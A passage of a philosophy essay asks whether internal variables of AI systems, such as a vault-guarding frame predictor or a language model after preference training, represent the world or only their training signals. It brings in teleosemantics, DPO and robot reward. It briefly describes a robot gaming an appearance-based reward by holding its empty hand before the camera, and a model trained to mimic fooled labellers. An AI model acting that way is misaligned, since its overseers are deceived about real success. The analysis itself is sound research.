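However, animals also learn from signals during their lives. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar water, and that only the sweet taste strengthens the connections involved. A researcher could teach the rat the same habit with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no useful energy. So taste is a kind of measurement, and it can indicate food when there is none. If the measurement objection is sound, the rat's learned state seems to represent only that a sweet taste is coming. Yet we readily say that the rat expects food and that saccharin fools it. A defender of the diamond reading can ask us to treat the network the same way.

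An ordinary rat's state is better understood as being about food than as being only about sweetness, because taste has an evolved function of its own. Rats find sweetness rewarding because ancestors that did so ate more sugar, which gave them energy. The taste system therefore has the function of steering learning towards energy-rich food. A state that the rat acquires through this system inherits a function from it, as a chameleon's new skin pattern inherits one from the mechanism that produced it. The state's function is to correspond to food, so it is false when the lever delivers saccharin. Garson and Papineau's view of drugs points towards the sweetness-only answer, since they hold that connections which persist because they lead to a drug have the function of getting the drug.

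On this answer, a signal can pass on a function concerning food if food helped to shape the signal. The frame predictor is different because diamonds had no influence on the engineers' choice of squared error. The engineers would have made the same choice for footage of an empty room.

The theory doesn't clearly settle what a rat's connections represent if the rat has only ever had saccharin. The connections persisted because they brought sweet tastes, but the taste system that strengthened them is for finding energy, and these two functions support different contents. We should expect the same uncertainty about a network if its training signal often failed to match the diamond.

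### What designers can pass on

Engineers could give a training signal the right kind of history by selecting sensors for how well they detect diamonds. Suppose they test fifty sensors in vaults, open the vaults by hand to check the readings, discard every sensor that was wrong, and train the network on the best one left. That sensor is in use because its readings correlated with the presence of diamonds, much as the taste for sweetness survived because sweet things contained energy. A variable that the network develops through training on this signal could then inherit the function of tracking the diamond. If the sensor is a scale, a lump of lead on it would make the variable false, as saccharin makes the rat's state false.

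Opening a vault and looking inside is also a measurement, but on the consumer theory, natural selection and learning have already made the engineers' perceptual states about objects. The regress of objections therefore ends with the engineers, and the network gets its connection to diamonds from them.

Usually, though, engineers choose a signal with a purpose in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that designers' intentions, when they succeed, are enough to give a language model a proper function in Millikan's sense, namely answering questions with true sentences. One of its examples is a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3°F. The thermostat has no intentions, but its display can be true because someone designed it to show the temperature. We take the display to be about the temperature, not the voltage in the sensor that controls it.

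This is a good model for a sensor, but it is harder to extend to the predictor. The engineers built the predictor to forecast frames, which supports the frames reading. The owner wants to keep the diamond, but that wish concerns the whole vault system. Nobody designed the variable, either. A thermostat's designers choose its parts for what they do, whereas gradient descent produced the variable without the engineers knowing that it would. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Hurshman, who concludes from this kind of ignorance that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions.

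*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects that conclusion. On its account, a system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's functions are whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming the plates is a function of the minerals.

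In the vault case, this account supports the view that the variable represents the diamond, even if the network was trained only on frames. The owner uses the system to keep the diamond safe, and the variable helps by carrying information about the diamond. Its correlation with the frames helps only to the extent that the frames correlate with the diamond.

But if a film studio bought a copy of the network to generate footage of vaults, the same variable in the copy would be about frames. The account's defenders can accept this, since they want content to explain how a component contributes to the task for which people currently use the system. Researchers often want to know this when they look inside a network. In the vault, though, the account makes the variable's error depend on what the owner wanted. We already knew that the owner wanted the diamond and lost it, so calling the variable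 false adds little to what we know about the network itself. The account also differs from Millikan's teleosemantics, because it lets present use override the history of the producer and consumer.

### Six signals

Engineers could replace or supplement frame prediction in several ways. For each, the table gives the consumer of the variable, the condition for the consumer's success, and a situation in which the signal fails to track the diamond.

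| Training signal | Consumer | Success condition | Where the signal and the diamond come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | layers that produce an answer | the answer matches the label | a picture fools the labeller |
| A trusted extra sensor | layers that predict its reading | the prediction matches the reading | lead replaces the diamond on the scale |
| The true state in a simulator | layers that report the state | the report matches the program's record | the network moves to a real vault |
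| Prediction of learned features | layers that predict the features | the predicted features match the computed ones | a picture produces the same features |
| Reward for physical results | layers that choose actions | the action brings about the rewarded result | something else produces that result |
| Retention for keeping the diamond | the parts that choose actions | the diamond stays in the vault | a substitute does the diamond's work equally well |

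The variable can gain a new function only if the training signal affects the weights that produce or use it, or affects whether those weights survive. If engineers freeze the predictor and train a separate reporter on human labels, the labels shape the reporter but leave the history of the predictor's variable unchanged. The reporter can learn to interpret the variable, but this doesn't give the variable the function of tracking the diamond.

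### Human labels and the dispute over language models

Philosophers have discussed human labels mainly in connection with language models. The basic training of these models, called *pre-training*, rewards them for predicting the next piece of text, much as a frame predictor is rewarded for predicting the next frame. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of a model's internal states can nevertheless represent the world if they meet two conditions. Such a state must carry information about a thing in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

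They think language models meet the first condition because people's dealings with the world influenced the text they wrote. To show how a model could also meet the second, they distinguish its *proximate* function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from its *ultimate* functions. An ultimate function is a broader task, such as describing the world accurately, that the model achieves by predicting text.

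Their main argument concerns the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. A method called direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable. If *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, its loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

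Here *π* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and *β* controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states this process favours acquire the function of tracking facts, because they help the model give true answers.

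The measurement objection applies to this argument. The formula has a term for which answer the judges preferred but none for whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that this further training redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise holds that language models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. If so, a variable trained on labels in the vault case would represent that a person would judge the diamond to be there.

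The strength of this objection depends on the kind of mistakes judges make. If they share a misconception, training rewards the model for learning it, just as labellers who miss tampering favour the human simulator, and the case for content about beliefs is strong. But if their mistakes are random slips, the model can't predict them from the answers, so it can't do better than to prefer the true answer every time. Training then doesn't reward it for modelling the judges separately from the facts, and the objection rests entirely on the claim that facts explain the model's success only by influencing the judges.

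The parity with taste helps Coelho Mollo and Millière here. If a company tests its judges on questions with known answers and dismisses the inaccurate ones, it uses the remaining judges' labels partly because they correlate with the truth. The model's states could inherit a function from this selection, even though the loss depends only on preferences. But a company might instead select judges whose choices make its product popular, and then the labels would have a different selection history. Ruyant's proposal in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* would fit that history better. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions that their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. He means representation in the sense in which scientific models represent their subjects, so his proposal doesn't directly answer the teleosemantic question,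 but "an answer the company would accept" is a serious candidate for what such training rewards.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to any inheritance of this kind. A frog goes hungry when its detector misfires, but a language model faces no such consequence when it is wrong about the world. He argues that the model's selection history relies on the human raters' connection to the world and doesn't establish a separate one.

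Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to the general worry about dependence on other people by pointing out that most of us have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet our thoughts are about uranium. This reply is convincing about information but less convincing about functions. When someone reads about uranium, they form beliefs using capacities that already have functions from evolution and their own earlier learning. The language model depends on people both for its information and for the standard by which training selects its states. This dependence doesn't rule out inherited functions, since a chameleon's skin pattern also gets its function from something else, but the uranium example alone doesn't establish that the model has them.

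Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that such training could determine whether a model represents the world, because he considers it a marginal procedure that does little to explain why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple organisms have meaningful states and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any. They are right that, on a historical theory, a short episode of training can matter a great deal. But the episode has to change or preserve the states whose content is in question, and a brief period of training on labels may leave many of the model's variables almost unchanged.

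Another objection is that the extra training changes nothing fundamental. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model is always predicting pieces of text, even when people determine which continuation is correct, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between pieces of text. This argument considers how the model produces its answer but neglects what determines whether the answer succeeds. A thermostat works entirely through electrical signals, but that doesn't make its display about electricity. Preference training uses the probabilities of texts, but it scores the texts by people's choices, which depend partly on facts outside the text.

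*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection and so provides a standard for error. If so, the model's states have functions, but whether a state is correct could still depend on the facts, the judges' beliefs or patterns in text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone may be enough in restricted domains, such as the board game that Othello-GPT learned. They don't extend this claim to CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, because they see no clear pressure on it to track anything in the world beyond what the matching requires. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they add that a model with pixel input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels. So their position gives little support to the diamond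 reading of a frame predictor unless training on the frames rewards tracking the diamond, as it does when wipes are common.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two language models with exactly the same weights. One had pre-training and training on human preferences, while the other had only pre-training and reached those weights by an extraordinary coincidence. They hold that the second model lacks whatever connection to the world the first gained from human preferences. By the same reasoning, if one predictor learned from frames and reliable labels and another reached the same weights from frames alone, their variables could differ in content because their training histories differ, even though no test of their behaviour would distinguish them.

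*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without having states directed at the world, at least when that competence is understanding. If so, human labels could make the vault system much safer without giving its variable the content its owner wanted.

### Sensors, simulators and features

Training on the readings of a trusted extra sensor removes the human labeller from the loss. The held-out camera discussed earlier was used only as a detector, and the search did not reward fooling it. The question here is whether training on the sensor's readings gives the variable a function concerning the diamond.

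The reason the scale was there can help answer that question, but its reliability doesn't. Suppose the scale was right in every training episode, so that its output and the diamond always occurred together. Frames and diamonds also always occurred together in the training run without tampering, and that didn't defeat the frames reading. If engineers kept the scale because its output agreed with what they found in the vault, its history resembles that of the taste for sweetness. If they took it from a drawer and never checked it, they may still have intended it to detect the diamond, but the diamond played no part in why they kept it.

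A simulator allows a more direct approach, because the program that draws the footage also records whether the simulated diamond is present. Engineers can score the network's answer against that record. In the vault world, this means putting D itself into the loss. Training then rewards the network for distinguishing a diamond from a picture, even if no wipe ever occurs.

Training on the diamond's true state gives the network the correct answers to learn from, but it can't supply information that the footage lacks.

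Within the simulation, this answers the measurement objection well, because the score depends on the fact we want the variable to represent. But no real diamond contributed to the network's successes. On the consumer theory, the variable's mapping rule connects it with simulated diamonds, or perhaps with an entry in the program's memory. The simulated diamond and the entry can also differ. If a programming error lets the diamond fall through the floor of the simulated room while the entry still lists it as "present", training will reward the network for matching the entry.

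When engineers connect the network to a real camera, the variable may work well, but we still need to explain how it acquired the function of representing real vaults. It may inherit this function from the simulator, especially if engineers repeatedly compared the simulator with real vaults and corrected it. Or further training in a real vault may give it a new function. Success in simulation alone doesn't make the variable about real vaults, just as success in a computer game about frogs doesn't give a program states about real flies.

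Predicting learned features might seem to bring the content closer to objects, because it frees the network from reproducing every pixel. V-JEPA 2, the video model that Xie and Alanwar tested with hidden balls, learns in this way. Write *E* for its encoder, *P* for its prediction stage, *x* for the visible parts of a clip and *y* for the complete clip. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, *Ē*, supplies the target features. Leaving out details of how the model marks the hidden positions, we can write the loss as

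$$L = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)_{\text{hidden}} \rVert_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and target features.

Such a model can ignore details that are hard to predict and matter little to its features, such as the exact flicker of light on a wall. That may encourage it to form variables for stable objects. But for the consumer theory, this signal is even closer to the network than the frames are, because the prediction stage succeeds when it matches features that a copy of the network's own encoder computes. If a picture and a diamond give the same features, replacing one with the other does not change the loss.

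Ryder's theory gives a more favourable result because V-JEPA 2 matches two internal quantities computed from different parts of its input, much as a cortical cell's dendrites match one another. A persisting object would explain why the two quantities can match. But gradient descent still isn't built to find such objects in particular, and in Xie and Alanwar's clips the prediction stage lost almost all information about the hidden ball.

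### Rewarding what an action brings about

Training a network to act changes the argument more than any of these signals does. Suppose a robot has to lift the diamond, and a scale in its hand determines the reward. If the robot takes action *a* in a vault in state *w*, the reward has the form

$$r = m(\text{result of } a \text{ in } w).$$

In prediction, the recorded frame doesn't depend on the network's forecast, and the forecast has to match it. The scale's reading, by contrast, results from what the robot does. If the robot closes its hand where there is something heavy, the scale registers the weight. With the robot's variable held fixed, the robot's success still depends on something heavy being in that place. The reading is part of the success, as nourishment is for the frog, and not a condition that the variable had to match beforehand.

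So the measurement objection doesn't hold for every signal, because a signal can come from a sensor while the condition that explains the consumer's success is out in the world. An opponent could say that the variable represents that the scale *would* show a high reading if the hand closed here. But we could say equally well that the frog's state represents that a strike here would bring nourishment. If we prefer "food here" for the frog, we need a reason not to prefer "heavy thing here" for the robot.

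This content is about something in the world, but not yet about diamonds. A lump of lead would earn the same reward. A second test, in which the robot has to scratch glass with the object, would exclude the lead, but some other hard stones would still pass. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of artificial systems may be partly "alien", because training can reward distinctions that don't match our concepts. "Something of about this weight and hardness" would be a mild example.

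A reward based on appearances gives weaker support for the claim that a variable has the function of tracking the diamond. If the reward depends on whether the robot appears on camera to have lifted the diamond, the robot might earn it by holding its empty hand between the camera and the pedestal, so that it seems to be gripping the stone. On the consumer theory, we could disregard a single lucky success of this kind. But if this became the robot's usual method, the presence of a diamond where the hand closed would no longer be the common explanation of its past successes.

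Having a body isn't enough either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but their success or failure doesn't change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that the robot's body gives the model's states no new connection to the world. They are more hopeful about networks such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, whose further training connects images and instructions with a robot's movements. They suggest that this training gives internal states functions tied to physical success.

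RT-2 and OpenVLA, however, learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. Their loss compares the movement the network proposes with the movement in the recording, and the robot doesn't have to move during training. Physical success can influence such a network if people keep only the demonstrations that worked, but that influence passes through people's choices, as it does with labels. The argument about the scale applies more directly to a robot that tries actions itself and learns from their results.

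### Keeping the systems that keep the diamond

Retention comes closest to the frog's case. Imagine a thousand workshops, each with a vault and a system that guards its diamond. Once a month, each workshop takes out the diamond to cut hard stone. If a thief has replaced the diamond with glass, the workshop can't cut the stone and goes out of business, and its system is lost too. Successful workshops open new branches and copy their systems into them. Nobody has to inspect the diamond or score the system, because the glass fails at the job.

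A system survives here only if a working diamond stays in its vault. If systems differ in how well a variable tracks the diamond, and the parts that operate the doors and alarms use that variable, then the better versions survive because they respond to the diamond, not merely to footage of it. The consumer theory can assign them content about the diamond, much as it assigns the frog content about food. But "something hard enough to cut stone is here" would fit the history slightly better, since an equally hard artificial crystal would also keep the workshop open.

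In ordinary commercial retention, by contrast, an owner looks through the glass, believes she sees the diamond and renews the contract because of that belief. A good enough fake would have led to the same decision, so the renewal is another human label, one that covers months of operation. For a variable to acquire the function of tracking the diamond, the diamond's absence has to cause the system's removal even when nobody notices the theft.

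Retention also provides far less information than gradient descent. Choosing one of a thousand systems supplies at most about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Training on footage, by contrast, uses every pixel of every frame. Retention is therefore unlikely to build a diamond variable from nothing, though it could preserve one that frame prediction had already produced.

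Retaining the successful systems also preserves whatever else they contain. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears the content in a system made of several parts, and suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories. If all thousand systems had identical variables and differed only in the quality of their door locks, selective survival would give the locks a function but add nothing to the variable's function. Retention can contribute to the variable's function only if differences in the variable affect which systems last.

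Training would first have shaped a retained predictor's variable to forecast frames, and the workshops would later have kept it because it helped to guard diamonds. Philosophers who think that recent selection determines a thing's function can say that the variable came to represent the diamond. They need not say exactly when this happened, just as nobody can name the generation in which feathers that kept animals warm acquired the function of helping them fly.
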